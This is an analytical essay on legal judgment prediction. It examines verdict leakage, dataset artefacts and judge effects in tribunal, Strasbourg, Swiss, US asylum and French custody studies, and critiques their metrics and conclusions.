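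Watson and colleagues stress that 200 phrases also scored higher than the human experts, 56 to 51. That comparison is less striking than it sounds, because macro-F1 gives a rare outcome as much weight as a common one. This weighting makes a large difference in the earlier study by Xie and colleagues, which predicted one outcome per case. With full and partial wins combined and each outcome weighted by its frequency, the study's two experts had an F-score of 81.0, against 69.7 for GPT-3.5. Averaging the published scores for the three outcomes equally, as macro-F1 does, gives 54.3 for the experts and 53.6 for GPT-3.5. The experts' 11-point lead almost disappears because they correctly identified none of the 11 "other" cases among 1,371.

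"Other" outcomes are more common in the claim-level data, so missing them is a more serious mistake there. Even so, the experts had about a minute and a half per claim and no feedback, while the trained models could learn from 32,030 labelled claims how often tribunals postpone a decision. The experts also saw the same giveaways, so a lack of leaked information can't explain their lower score.

The second experiment tests how much the model relies on the flagged phrases. The team trained the model with the phrases included, then removed them only from the test claims, and the score fell by 1.42 points. Some of that drop probably occurred because the model's other weights had been fitted with the phrases present. Retraining without them recovered 0.77 points.

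The third experiment used that retrained model to test recoverability, and the optimistic conclusion is based on its result. The model scored only 0.65 points below the original. Watson and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and if accuracy had changed by the same amounts, the two drops would equal about 16 and 7 claims out of 1,128. It is therefore safer to say the loss was small than to rely on its exact size.

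The first and third results show that the flagged phrases alone can give the model most of its accuracy, yet removing them barely lowers it. The remaining phrases must therefore supply nearly all the same predictive information. The optimistic reading depends on what that information is. If it were the strength of the worker's case, there would be little to worry about, but the flagged phrases themselves suggest some more worrying possibilities.

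### A giveaway or the name of a claim?

Watson and colleagues give "unauthorised deduction from" as an example of a flagged phrase that points to a win, but it is also part of the ordinary name for a type of claim. Part II (Protection of wages) of the Employment Rights Act 1996 gives workers a "right not to suffer unauthorised deductions", and a worker whose employer has withheld pay could use those words on the claim form, before any ruling.

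The phrase may predict wins simply because claims of that type often succeed. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Employment Tribunals and EAT Statistics, 2011-12* (2012), 5,100 complaints about deductions succeeded at a hearing in the year to March 2012 and 2,300 failed. For race discrimination, 140 succeeded and 810 failed. Somebody who knew only the type of complaint could be right 69% of the time by predicting a win in every deductions case, and 85% of the time by predicting a loss in every race discrimination case. These figures exclude withdrawn and settled complaints, so the rates in the claim-level dataset will differ, but the contrast between the two types is very large.

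The worker knows the type of claim from the start, so it does not leak the verdict. But it isn't part of the merits of an individual claim either. A tribunal is not allowed to reject a complaint of race discrimination because most such complaints fail. A model that relies on the type of claim is using a shortcut that would still work in live cases, but it would give every worker with the same type of claim much the same forecast.

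This could account for much of the duplication. If the audit flagged several phrases that name or suggest a type of claim, a model using only those phrases would score well because it had learned how often each type succeeds. Removing them would lower accuracy only slightly because other phrases, such as "deduction from wages", identify the same type. We could then learn little from either result about leakage or the merits. A model trained only on the type of claim would show how much accuracy comes from that information alone. The tribunal already assigns every case one or more of 54 codes for the subject of the dispute, which could be used to train it.

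Other flagged phrases are ambiguous because they end before the word that determines their meaning. "Claimant failed to" might continue with "prove", which would be a finding, or with "attend the disciplinary meeting", which both sides may have known about for months. "Sought to amend" describes a request a party makes before the final decision.

The human check does little to support the audit. A law professor and a doctoral student judged 30 of the phrases, ten from each of DeepSeek's categories (explicit leakage, implicit leakage and no leakage). They agreed with each other on 73%, while the student agreed with DeepSeek on 67% and the professor on 53%. DeepSeek had flagged 20 of the 30 as leaks, so a reviewer who called every phrase a leak would also have matched it 67% of the time, and one who tossed a coin would have matched it about 50% of the time.

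Watson and colleagues acknowledge the variation and reply that the experiments need a list that covers the strongest cues, even if it contains some mistakes. That standard is reasonable for the recoverability test, where wrongly flagging a harmless phrase only makes the test harder for the model. It doesn't suit the sufficiency test, where each wrongly flagged phrase may raise the score of a model that is supposed to use only leaks.

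### Leaks outside the list

The 30-phrase check can't establish good coverage either, because it included only ten of the 4,800 phrases that DeepSeek had left unflagged. Even if both reviewers had cleared all ten, the 95% confidence interval for the share of leaks among the unflagged phrases would still have extended to about a quarter. That would be about 1,200 phrases, six times as many as the audit found.

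Overlapping trigrams make the problem worse. The phrase "the claimant failed to establish" contains three: "the claimant failed", "claimant failed to" and "failed to establish". If the audit flagged only the second, and the masking removed only that feature, the other two would still give the model nearly the same clue.

Deleting a list of giveaway words can miss much of the wording that reveals a ruling. In an early study, *Predicting the Law Area and Decisions of French Supreme Court Cases* (2017), Şulea, Zampieri and colleagues deleted the words that named each ruling from 126,865 case descriptions. They then inspected the 20 most informative remaining words, noticed verb forms such as "casse" (quashes), and deleted those too. A simple classifier still achieved an F1 score of 97.0 over six kinds of ruling, compared with 47.7 for random guesses weighted by how often each ruling occurred.

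Şulea and colleagues then looked for the facts of the cases among the highest-ranked two- and three-word phrases, but found fragments such as "et pour etre" and "sur interpretation". They concluded that these reflected formulas typical of a particular ruling. They also suggest that the French court may be more predictable than others. They may be right, but if a court writes each kind of ruling to a formula, a classifier will score well on its rulings however hard the cases are to forecast.

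A more recent project cleaned its data much more thoroughly and still kept finding leaks. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies how much of human judgment can be put into words, and an appendix describes how its collection of American court rulings was built. The winner could be predicted from the first version with an AUC of about 0.82, but the extracted "facts" included verdicts and awards, and 17–22% of the opinions dealt with matters that arise after a verdict, such as legal fees.

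The team rebuilt the collection and revised the extraction prompt six times, telling a language model to keep only events from before the ruling. A separate call to a language model then tried to name the winner from the facts alone, and the team kept making corrections until this check found no genuine leaks. But a comparison of word frequencies across the collection found more leaks, including settlement language and stock sentences about sending a case back. Such wording may reveal little in a single case but still correlate with one outcome across thousands of cases. DeepSeek's audit of the tribunal phrases has the same weakness as the language model check, because DeepSeek judged each phrase by its meaning without seeing which outcomes the phrase appeared with.

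Counting how often a suspicious phrase appears in won and lost cases can also show that it doesn't reveal the outcome. In the American collection, one stock phrase about sending a case back appeared in 96% of both won and lost cases, so it could hardly have identified the winner. Spangher and colleagues found that removing all such language lowered the AUC by at most 0.017. A similar count for each of the 200 tribunal phrases, within a single type of claim, would help separate real giveaways from names of claims.

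Summaries written by a language model can add clues to the verdict that were not in the court's text. Spangher and colleagues read 60 cases by hand and found that 5 of the 20 fact summaries from one area of law were invented. The originals were short forms that sent a case back by consent and contained no facts, and the language model had filled the gap from a template. Four of the five had the same label. Similar records made up 5% of that collection and had the positive label 94% of the time. Dropping them lowered the AUC of a word-counting model from 0.740 to 0.719, but that of a fine-tuned language model only from 0.784 to 0.782.

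The tribunal study also depends on summaries by a language model. Xie and colleagues told GPT-4 to keep strictly to the text, and they dropped cases for which it had extracted no substantial facts. Dropping those cases removes empty summaries but would not catch an invented one. Legal experts had checked similar extractions in a related study and found them generally satisfactory, so there is no particular reason to suspect a fault as large as the American one. If there were such a fault, masking phrases would not fix it.

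Some of the surviving accuracy on the tribunal summaries quite likely comes from legitimate signal, since texts from before a decision can help to predict it. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026), a model limited to information available before a case ended had an AUC of 0.81 for plaintiff wins and 0.74 for settlements. It chose correctly among win, loss and settlement for 61% of roughly 140,000 documents, though it identified only 40% of the documents from cases that plaintiffs won. The legitimate signal in the tribunal summaries may again consist largely of information about which kinds of case tend to succeed.

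Scoring the retrained model separately on the 839 clean and 289 leaky claims would make better use of the existing tribunal data. If masking removed most of the leakage, the model's advantage on the leaky claims should have shrunk. If the advantage is as large as before, the model must have found the same giveaways in phrases that weren't on the masking list. The overall score of 61.62 can't distinguish these cases because it averages over both groups.

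### Tone

Removing every giveaway phrase would still leave the tone of the account. A judge may describe the same conduct by an employer as abrupt or careless after deciding for the worker, but as firm after deciding for the employer. Xie and colleagues warn that such wording could influence both the models and the human experts in their study.

Spangher and colleagues tested this on their American rulings with a tone probe, which predicts the winner from the framing of the facts alone. Its AUCs in three areas of law were 0.627, 0.603 and 0.551. Models given the full facts did much better. When trained on earlier cases and tested on later ones, for example, they scored 0.750, 0.722 and 0.700 in the same areas.

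The probe's AUC differed greatly between stages of a case, which the averages don't show. For rulings after a trial, where the judge writes findings of fact after deciding, the AUC was 0.718 in one area of law and 0.656 in another. For motions to dismiss, in which the defendant asks the court to reject the case at the outset, the facts come from the plaintiff's complaint, and the AUC was only 0.573 and 0.538. For summary judgment, a ruling on the written evidence without a trial, it was 0.601 and 0.527.

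Spangher and colleagues attribute the difference to who wrote the facts. That explanation fits the numbers well, but the comparison is between different cases at different stages, whereas the Strasbourg experiment followed the same cases from early summary to judgment. Complaints also favour the plaintiff almost by definition, so their tone varies less and gives a model fewer cues. After a trial, the judge has heard the witnesses, and an account that sounds bad for the employer may accurately report bad conduct, so part of the 0.718 could reflect the evidence. But the low figures for motions to dismiss may still reflect some judicial framing, because the extracts come from court opinions, in which the judge chooses what to repeat from the complaint.

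Most of the American collection comes from the earlier stages, where Spangher and colleagues report an AUC of 0.53 to 0.60 for the effect of framing. The tribunal data probably resemble the trial rulings more closely. Xie and colleagues excluded one-page decisions, many of which record a withdrawal or an employer's failure to respond, and kept longer judgments, which more often contain findings and reasons. Tone could therefore matter more in the tribunal data than in most of the American cases, unless GPT-4's short summaries made it more neutral.

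Deleting 200 phrases would remove little of a tone that runs through the whole account. To measure the tone's effect, researchers would have to compare the tribunal's version of the facts with the worker's claim form and the employer's written response. Watson and colleagues report that both documents remain largely inaccessible to researchers.

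## What can a model learn from the way a case file was put together?

People who build a dataset of rulings decide which documents to include, which sections to keep and how to label them, and those decisions can create cues of their own. A well-documented example is a 2019 Strasbourg benchmark of about 11,000 statements of facts, each labelled by whether the court found a violation of at least one article. In *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) examined the benchmark with a specialist in the court's law and found that in most of the training cases labelled "no violation", the court had never ruled on the merits.

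### Two kinds of document under one label

The training set contained 3,551 violations and 3,549 non-violations. In 2,608 of the non-violations, the court had declared the application inadmissible, for example because the applicant had missed the deadline or had not first gone through the national courts. Such a decision leaves open whether the state broke the Convention.

The two kinds of document also have different layouts. A full judgment gives the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer in a procedure section before the facts, while an inadmissibility decision usually gives them in the first sentence of the facts. The benchmark contains only the facts sections, so the stock sentence about who represented the applicant appears only in the inadmissible cases. The paragraph numbers also differ, because the first few in a full judgment belong to the procedure section.

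| Training files | Violation | "No violation" |
|---|---|---|
| Inadmissible cases | 0 | 2,608 |
| Average first paragraph number | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| Files containing "represented" | 17% | 68% |
| Average number of sentences | 55 | 35 |

By these figures, predicting "no violation" if a file contains "represented" and "violation" if it doesn't would be right about 75% of the time.

This is a construction artefact, because the benchmark gives two kinds of document the same label. It is also partly a leak, because the type of document depends on how the court disposed of the case. It would be sensible to forecast admissibility from information such as the filing date and the earlier proceedings, but not from the format of the court's refusal.

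### What happened when the cues changed

Santosh and colleagues first trained a version of LEGAL-BERT that processes a long file in blocks and combines the results. It reached a macro-F1 of 81.23 (out of 100). When they deleted the paragraph numbers from the test files, the same model scored 51.16. Tossing a coin would score about 49, given that violations made up 66% of the test files (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2023, *Taking the Law More Seriously by Investigating Design Choices*).

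Part of that 30-point drop may reflect unfamiliar input, as with the phrases that Watson and colleagues removed only from their test claims, but their loss was 1.4 points. The model evidently relied heavily on the numbers. Yet a model that Santosh and colleagues trained and tested on files without numbers scored 82.67, slightly more than the original, so something else in the files must have made up for the missing numbers. The opening sentence about the applicant's lawyer is an obvious candidate.

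They then inserted the word "represented" into the facts of a case that had ended in a violation, and the predicted label flipped. They don't report how often this works, so the example only illustrates the effect. The edit is still a clean counterfactual, because the word has no bearing on whether a state violated anyone's rights.

### Finding the cues and training them away

A researcher who notices the paragraph numbers can delete them. To find less obvious cues, Santosh and colleagues used decision trees, simple classifiers that here sorted files through a series of yes-or-no questions about which words each file contained. They limited each tree to three levels of questions, noted the words it used, deleted those words from the data and trained another tree. Repeating this reveals strong cues that one large tree might leave out because it had already used an equivalent.

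To keep out rare words that match a label by coincidence, they ranked each word t by its local mutual information with each label y:

LMI(t, y) = p(t, y) × log(p(t | y) / p(t))

The logarithm measures how much more common the word is under that label than overall. For example, "represented" appears in 68% of non-violation files and about 42% of all files, a ratio of 1.6. The first factor gives more weight to word-label pairs that occur often.

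The court specialist then classified each word as legally relevant or spurious. For the task of predicting any violation, the spurious words were "represented", "national", "mr", "summarised", "practising", "lawyer", "agent" and "paragraph". Most would fit the stock sentence about the applicant. The trees scored nearly as well as the neural models, so a few words could account for much of what the benchmark measured.

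Sorting was harder on a newer dataset that contains only admissible cases and records which articles the court found violated. There the specialist marked "arrested", "detained" and "investigation", among other words, as spurious. She judged whether each word, taken alone, could enter into legal reasoning. She rejected "religious", for instance, because restrictions related to religion can fall under several articles and the word doesn't help to decide whether any of them was violated. But detention is the subject of a complaint about the right to liberty, so a model that has to ignore "detained" may lose information about the merits as well as the shortcut.

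The last step, adversarial training, hides the spurious cues from the classifier. The model has a feature extractor F, which turns a file x into a list of numbers, and a classifier C, which predicts the verdict y from those numbers. Santosh and colleagues added discriminators, small extra networks that predict unwanted attributes from the same numbers. For each attribute aₖ, such as whether the file contains "represented", there is a discriminator Dₖ. With L as the penalty for wrong predictions, training pursues two goals at once:

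- adjust each Dₖ to minimise L(Dₖ(F(x)), aₖ)
- adjust F and C to minimise L(C(F(x)), y) − Σₖ λₖ L(Dₖ(F(x)), aₖ)

The first objective trains each discriminator to detect its attribute as well as possible. In the second, the first term rewards correct verdicts, and the minus sign rewards features from which the discriminators predict badly. The weight λₖ determines how much accuracy the model will trade for hiding an attribute. Suppose that a word appears in half the files, λ is 0.5, and the discriminator's penalty is 0.30 because it can usually detect the word. If the extractor removes every trace of the word, the discriminator can only guess, and its penalty rises to 0.69. Hiding the word therefore improves the second objective as long as the verdict penalty rises by less than 0.5 × 0.39, or about 0.2.

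A gradient reversal layer between F and each discriminator makes it possible to pursue both goals in a single training run. The layer passes the features to the discriminator unchanged but multiplies the gradients that come back by −λ, so the updates to F hinder the discriminator instead of helping it.

Santosh and colleagues applied this to the spurious words, the length of the file and the respondent state, although it is debatable whether a model should ignore the state. They don't report whether a new classifier could still recover the hidden attributes. This matters because a discriminator can fail while the information is still there. In one example from *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), the discriminator's accuracy had fallen to 49.0%, but a new classifier with the same design and training data reached 56.0% on the finished features.

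### Comparing the model's focus with an expert's

All this was meant to make the model rely on the legally relevant passages. To check whether it did, the specialist read 25 test files and marked the paragraphs she thought pointed to a violation. Santosh and colleagues then scored each paragraph's influence on the model with Integrated Gradients, an attribution method. It moves step by step from a neutral input to the real text, adds up how strongly the output responds to each token along the way, and assigns each token a share of the prediction. If the specialist had marked six paragraphs in a file, the researchers took the six with the highest scores and counted how many she had also marked.

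| Model | Macro-F1 | Agreement with expert (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of paragraphs | – | 28.22 |
| Original | 81.23 | 29.73 |
| Paragraph numbers deleted | 82.67 | 31.53 |
| Numbers deleted, state hidden | 81.22 | 33.37 |
| Numbers deleted, length hidden | 81.99 | 33.58 |
| Numbers deleted, spurious words hidden | 82.00 | 33.77 |
| All corrections | 81.53 | 34.48 |

The original model was 1.5 points above chance, well within the standard error of about three points. All the corrections together raised it to six points above chance, but nearly two-thirds of its top paragraphs were still outside the expert's selection. The full set of corrections differed significantly from deleting the numbers alone on these files (p = 0.013), but not on another 25 files from the validation data (p = 0.164).

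The specialist who marked the paragraphs had also chosen the spurious words, so the gain might partly reflect her own view of what matters. A second comparison, on the newer dataset, makes this less likely because Santosh and colleagues used paragraph annotations that a different team had collected. Agreement rose from 40.10 to 45.95, where chance agreement was 36.65. However, that team had marked the facts that supported an allegation, without identifying which ones decided it.

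Macro-F1 stayed between 81 and 83 throughout, so nobody could tell from it which models relied on the layout. Someone choosing by score would have picked the model with only the numbers deleted, even though the fully corrected one agreed better with the expert. The stable score is also a reason to doubt how much the corrections removed. The test still mixed inadmissible cases with full judgments, so any remaining difference between the two kinds of document could have raised the score. Santosh and colleagues suspect that the model had partly shifted to other spurious attributes that their method could not reveal.

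A more charitable explanation is that the paragraphs a lawyer finds relevant may not be the ones that best predict the outcome, and training a model only to predict doesn't favor them. An overview, *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP* (2024), cites a study in which people's predictions of judgments were close to random and legal knowledge made no difference. The sample of marked files was also lopsided. It had twenty violations and five inadmissible cases but, it seems, no case in which the court examined a complaint and rejected it, so it can't show what the model relies on in such cases.

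### How far to trust the agreement scores

Attribution scores are uncertain evidence of what a model uses. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a class of methods that includes Integrated Gradients can do no better than random guessing at inferring a model's behaviour, including at finding spurious features, even for moderately complex models. The paper adds that once the question is concrete, running the model repeatedly on altered inputs can work better.

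*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested explanation methods on models trained to rely on known artefacts. The methods worked poorly when their user didn't know which artefact to look for. Attribution methods also sometimes pointed to an artefact that the model didn't use.

The fall from 81 to 51 is much stronger evidence than the agreement scores, because it comes from changing the input and watching the output. An agreement of 30% could mean that the model ignores the important paragraphs, or that the model uses them and Integrated Gradients fails to show it.

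The expert's selection is uncertain as well. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023) asked two human rights lawyers to mark the relevant words in 40 Strasbourg cases, separately for each article at issue. The lawyers' agreement with each other averaged 0.24 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Six models agreed with the lawyers even less, averaging between 0.09 and 0.12 with either one.

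Xu and colleagues also found that giving models the text of the relevant article raised macro-F1 from about 75–76 to 80–81, while the models' agreement with the lawyers barely changed. Even good agreement would not have proved that a model reasons correctly because, as the lawyers explained, two people may choose the same facts, interpret them differently and predict opposite outcomes.

### Cleaner Strasbourg data

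A later audit of the 2019 benchmark confirmed the labelling problem and found it was slightly worse. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) counted only 652 genuine non-violations among the 3,549 cases labelled that way in the training set. Besides the inadmissible cases, the rest included rulings that found a violation but did not state it in the keywords the benchmark's makers had searched for. In a 2021 successor, 726 of the 762 cases labelled as non-violations were genuine.

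Namazov and colleagues built a new collection without inadmissible cases, and LEGAL-BERT scored 0.77 on a balanced selection from it. A model can therefore score fairly high without relying on the difference between the two document types. Steging and colleagues got lower scores, with accuracies of 69% to 73% on balanced cases, after replacing every paragraph number in a different Strasbourg collection with the same symbol. They warn against comparing such figures closely with the earlier 82, because the datasets and measures differ. Some researchers now routinely remove the numbers, as in *Universal Legal Article Prediction via Tight Collaboration* (2025).

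The new collection apparently still has paragraph numbers. Namazov and colleagues used two methods to extract the text fragments behind each prediction, and a legal expert judged the fragments for ten violation cases. The expert found that they neither supported the finding nor were enough to reach it in nine cases for one method and seven for the other. In one Russian housing case, 14 of the 25 published fragments contain the number of a new paragraph. The paper lists "000 . 8 . on 28" as an irrelevant date, but it looks like the end of a sum of money followed by the start of paragraph 8. The model may still be using the numbering, or the extraction method may favour paragraph breaks. Deleting the numbers and testing again, as Santosh and colleagues did, would help show which.

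Labels can cause problems even when every case is admissible. The Strasbourg court decides most cases it examines in chambers of seven judges, and a few go to a Grand Chamber of 17, which can reach a different result. Steging and Zbiegień (2025), in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, trained models on fair-trial cases from one body or the other. They measured performance with a correlation coefficient, where 0 is equivalent to guessing and 100 is perfect. Models trained on chamber rulings scored 14 on later chamber cases and −5 on Grand Chamber cases. Models trained on Grand Chamber rulings scored 0 and 19 on the same two test sets. Each group of models seems to have learned something specific to the body whose rulings it was trained on, but there were only 34 Grand Chamber test cases and the results varied widely between training runs.

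### Another court, and a large language model

*Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction* (Santosh, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison with experts to Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court. Legal experts marked which passages in 108 cases supported or opposed the outcome. The researchers then deleted passages and measured how the model's confidence changed, which avoids some of the problems with Integrated Gradients. Again, better predictions did not reliably come with better agreement with the experts. Adding machine-translated training cases to a model for all three languages raised its macro-F1 on German cases from 68.7 to 70.6, while its F1 score for identifying supporting passages fell from 27.0 to 22.0.

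Agreement was poor in absolute terms too. In the French cases, the best model had an F1 score of 49 for supporting passages. Labeling every passage as supporting would have scored 56, because 39% of the deletions removed supporting passages.

The Swiss team also replaced the name of the lower court, about seven words in a text of 350, with that of another court. Depending on the model, this flipped up to 5% of predictions from approval to dismissal and about as many the other way. Unlike the Strasbourg layout, the lower court's name is known before the ruling, so it could still help predict new cases if appeals from some courts do succeed more often.

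A general-purpose language model that only receives instructions has less opportunity to learn such artefacts. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the facts and relevant national law from recent freedom-of-expression judgments and asked for a reasoned decision. Over 22 cases, its accuracy was 77% or 82%, depending on the instructions. Always answering "violation" would also have scored 77%, so the model beat that baseline by at most one case.

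The model's written reasons looked much better than that. They contained nearly all the steps the court follows and cited most of the factual paragraphs the court had relied on, though they also cited many others. The citations matched the court's with an F1 score of 0.51 to 0.53. This score can't be compared with the 34% from 2022, because it measures what the model cites, not what influenced its prediction. Three law students rated the reasons almost as thorough for wrong predictions (4.20 out of 5) as for correct ones (4.27).

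Raina and colleagues even gave the model information from after the verdict, a list of the precedents that the court had cited in its own assessment, so that the model could place them in its argument. A model trained on thousands of cases might have learned which precedents tend to accompany a violation. GPT-5.4 had the list and still did no better than always giving the most common answer.

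## Do models predict the case or the people in it?

Some models forecast verdicts fairly well without any text about the dispute. In *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions*, Dunn, Sagun and colleagues (2017) forecast US asylum decisions mainly from who the judge was and where the applicant came from. Applicants have to show persecution, or a well-founded fear of it, on grounds such as race, religion or political opinion, but the data contained nothing about what had happened to any of them.

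The researchers used 602,500 immigration court records, and asylum was granted in 35% of them. To prevent leakage, they kept only information they believed an applicant would have when the court announced the first hearing and the judge. They then trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, on 80% of the records and tested them on the rest.

| Information used | Accuracy | AUC |
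|---|---|---|
| None (always predicting denial) | 65% | 0.50 |
| Nationality and language | 70% | – |
| Judge | 71% | 0.74 |
| Judge and opening date | 73% | 0.77 |
| Judge and nationality | 76% | 0.82 |
| Judge, nationality and opening date | 78% | 0.84 |
| All information from the opening of the case | 82% | 0.88 |

Using the judge's name alone reduces the errors from 35 per hundred cases to 29, and adding nationality and date reduces them to 22. The abstract reports 80% accuracy using judge and nationality, but the results show 76%.

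The full model adds the applicant's language, the court, the type of application, details of the judge's career and whether the applicant had a lawyer. It is only four points better than a model using just judge, nationality and date. This gap doesn't measure how much the hearings contribute, because Dunn and colleagues describe all of this information as available at the start of the case, before any testimony. The lawyer may be an exception, since an applicant can hire one later. The researchers also don't mention testing the model on later years than it was trained on, and its forecasts for next year's cases could be less accurate if conditions in a country change quickly.

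### Predictable judges and short cases

Dunn and colleagues report that some judges were much more predictable than others, and that the highly predictable ones held fewer hearings on average before deciding. They suggest that these judges may be making snap or predetermined decisions. They argue that if a model could always predict the outcome once it had the judge's name, the judge could not be considering anything missing from the database. They add that the less predictable judges are probably not deciding at random, because they hold more hearings.

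A predictable judge may still study every file. Two judges could give each file equal attention and rank applications by strength in exactly the same way, yet one might grant the strongest 10% and the other the strongest 50%. Someone who knew only the judge's name could then correctly predict 90% of the first judge's decisions but only 50% of the second's. Dunn and colleagues accept that this arithmetic explains part of the link between low grant rates and predictability. They also found that judges with similar grant rates differed in predictability, which the arithmetic doesn't explain.

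The number of hearings may depend on the court as well. In *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases*, Raman, Vera and Manna (2022) found that 58.7% of asylum seekers without a lawyer were detained, compared with 17.4% of those with one. Those without a lawyer also had shorter cases on average, and only 2.7% of them received asylum, compared with 26.3% of those with one. A judge who mostly hears detained people would therefore tend to have a low grant rate, short cases and predictable outcomes, whether or not the judge decided hastily.

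Dunn and colleagues rely on random assignment of cases to rule out such differences between caseloads. But each court assigns cases at random only among its own judges, so judges in a detention centre and judges in a large city still see different people. The link with hearings would be more convincing if it held among judges in the same court who have similar grant rates.

### What random assignment can show

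When a single court assigns cases at random, a large gap between its judges' grant rates is strong evidence that the judges decide differently. Suppose a court randomly assigns 400 applications to each of two judges, and one grants 30% while the other grants 50%. Chance differences between the two sets of cases would rarely produce a gap of more than seven points, so most of the 20-point gap must come from the judges.

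The gap also means that at least 20% of applicants would have received a different answer from the other judge. The share could be as high as 80% if the two judges favoured entirely different applicants. Similarly, two judges with identical grant rates may disagree about many cases.

Without random assignment, a judge's record may reflect the cases as much as the judge. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) describes an asylum study by Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta that compared three judges with very high grant rates and three with very low ones. Minors and LGBT applicants were more likely to come before the strict judges, and their outcomes were 20% and 54% better, respectively, before the lenient ones. Zambrano concludes that the outcome depends more on which judge an applicant happens to get than on the merits. The comparison can't support that conclusion, because the researchers chose the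 judges for their extreme records and the uneven distribution of applicants shows that cases weren't randomly assigned. The strength of the claims could also have differed between the judges.

Zambrano also cites an experiment in which Medvedeva and two colleagues predicted Strasbourg rulings with 65% accuracy from the judges' surnames alone. Under the Convention, the judge elected for the state concerned sits on the case, so a model can often infer from the surnames which country is accused. Some countries lose far more often than others, so a model could achieve much of that accuracy without learning anything about how individual judges vote.

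Nationality raises the opposite difficulty, because it describes a person but can also indicate something about the merits of the claim. In the asylum data of Dunn and colleagues, applicants from China succeeded in 53% of cases and those from El Salvador in 9%. Conditions in the home country bear on whether an applicant's fear is well founded, so Raman and colleagues expect grant rates to differ by nationality and compare only applicants of the same nationality. The gap could also reflect prejudice, foreign policy, or who manages to find a lawyer. A model given only nationality must make the same forecast for a journalist who has received death threats and for someone from the same country who hasn't.

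Random assignment can settle part of this. If two judges in one court hear similar Chinese and Salvadoran applicants in the same years, conditions in China and El Salvador can't explain why one judge grants the two groups asylum at similar rates and the other doesn't. A gap that all the judges share could still come from those conditions or from the judges.

### Does politics explain 58.54% of asylum decisions?

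Raman and colleagues analysed 5,975,440 proceedings and concluded that the outcome depends mostly on the political climate and the individual judge rather than on the merits. They had no data on the merits. Their evidence is a classifier that uses two scores and, in their words, explains 58.54% of the variability in decisions.

Both scores compare a decision with others in the same cohort, meaning cases that share a nationality, court and five-year period. The partisanship score is the share of decisions made in a different political climate that went the other way. A different climate means a president from the other party, or a state that had voted for the other party. The consistency score measures how often other judges in the cohort reached the same result, averaged over all of a judge's decisions.

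The 58.54% is an R², which for a model that answers only yes or no can be written as

R² = 1 − (error rate) / (p(1 − p))

where p is the share of grants. Here p was about 0.129, so the denominator is 0.112. The classifier was wrong in 4.6% of cases, which gives an R² of about 0.59. The figure is thus another way of stating the error rate, and it says something about politics only if the two scores do.

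The researchers calculated each partisanship score from the decision that the classifier then had to predict, so the classifier could succeed even if politics had no influence. Suppose the judges in a cohort grant 10% of applications under every president and in every state. For a denied application, 10% of the decisions in other climates went the other way, so its score is 0.10. For a granted application, 90% did, so its score is 0.90. A classifier that answers "granted" whenever the score exceeds 0.5 would be right every time and have an R² of 100%.

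Raman and colleagues acknowledge "some leakage" but think the scores also contain separate information about politics and judges. The scores may contain such information, but the example shows that a high R² isn't evidence that they do. The partisanship score alone produced an R² of 0.592, slightly higher than the two scores produced together.

A judge's average consistency depends much less on any single decision, and on its own it predicted decisions slightly less accurately than always answering "denied" (86.98% against 87.1%). The judge may still matter, because when grants are this rare, a denial is the best guess both for a judge who approves 5% of applications and for one who approves 30%. AUC would have been a better measure, since it shows whether a model ranks the more lenient judge's cases higher.

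The average consistency score of 0.79 is also less reassuring than it looks, because two judges who each granted 12.9% of applications at random would agree 77.5% of the time, mostly on denials.

### Training a model on a single judge

If judges decide differently from one another, a model trained on one judge's rulings should predict that judge better than a model trained on other judges' rulings. Zambrano tested this on French appeal rulings about where a child should live after the parents separate. The law gives judges wide discretion on this question. French law also prohibits using judges' names to analyse or predict their behaviour, so the study replaced the names with pseudonyms before linking them to outcomes. Violations carry up to five years in prison.

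The data contained 18,937 rulings, one for each child, from 10,306 cases. The child went to live with the mother in 67% of rulings, went to live with the father in 22%, and alternated between the two in about 10%. A language model, Llama 3.3, turned each judgment into a list of features, such as what each parent had requested, what the child wanted, any history of abuse, and the parents' work and housing. Zambrano then trained a specialist model for each of 13 judges, each on a few hundred rulings, and a general model on 11,975 rulings by other judges.

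The best specialist model had a macro-F1 of 92.85, and the best general model had 82.63. The two are different kinds of classifier, and the general model of the same kind as the specialist scored 80.35 in the same run. More importantly, 92.85 is the highest of many specialist scores and comes from only 63 test rulings, of which the model got three wrong. Only seven of the 63 rulings ended in shared residence, but that outcome counts for a third of the macro-F1. In a second run, with a slightly different balance of outcomes in the training data, the same judge's model made six errors and scored 86.54. Another judge's score rose from 76.19 to 86.35 between two such runs, a change about as large as the gap between the best specialist and the best general model.

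Averaging over all 13 judges reduces the effect of such luck. In the second run with random forests, the specialists averaged 84.6 on their own judges' cases and the general model scored 82.3 on its own test set, so the specialists' average advantage was about two points.

#### Moving a model to another judge

The transfer tests are stronger evidence because they compare models on the same cases. Among the random forests, every specialist beat the general model on its own judge's rulings, by 5.3 points on average. With each of the other two kinds of classifier, the specialist did better for nine of the 13 judges. The specialists usually did worse on other judges' cases, which Zambrano takes as a sign that each had learned one judge's habits.

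One of the exceptions was a model trained on a judge from Besançon, which scored 83.14 on that judge's cases and 92.14 on those of a judge in Saint-Denis. The model trained on the Saint-Denis judge scored only 84.68 on the same cases. Some judges' cases seem easier to predict, regardless of which judge the model was trained on. That may be true of the judge with the record score, since several models trained on other judges scored above 85 on that judge's cases.

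Siblings could also account for some of the drop. The cases averaged almost two children each, and siblings have the same parents and often the same outcome. Zambrano doesn't report keeping siblings together when splitting the data. If one child was in the training set and another in the test set, a specialist had an advantage on its own judge's cases that it lost on other judges' cases, and that the general model never had there. This effect of the data split could be mistaken for a judge's personal style.

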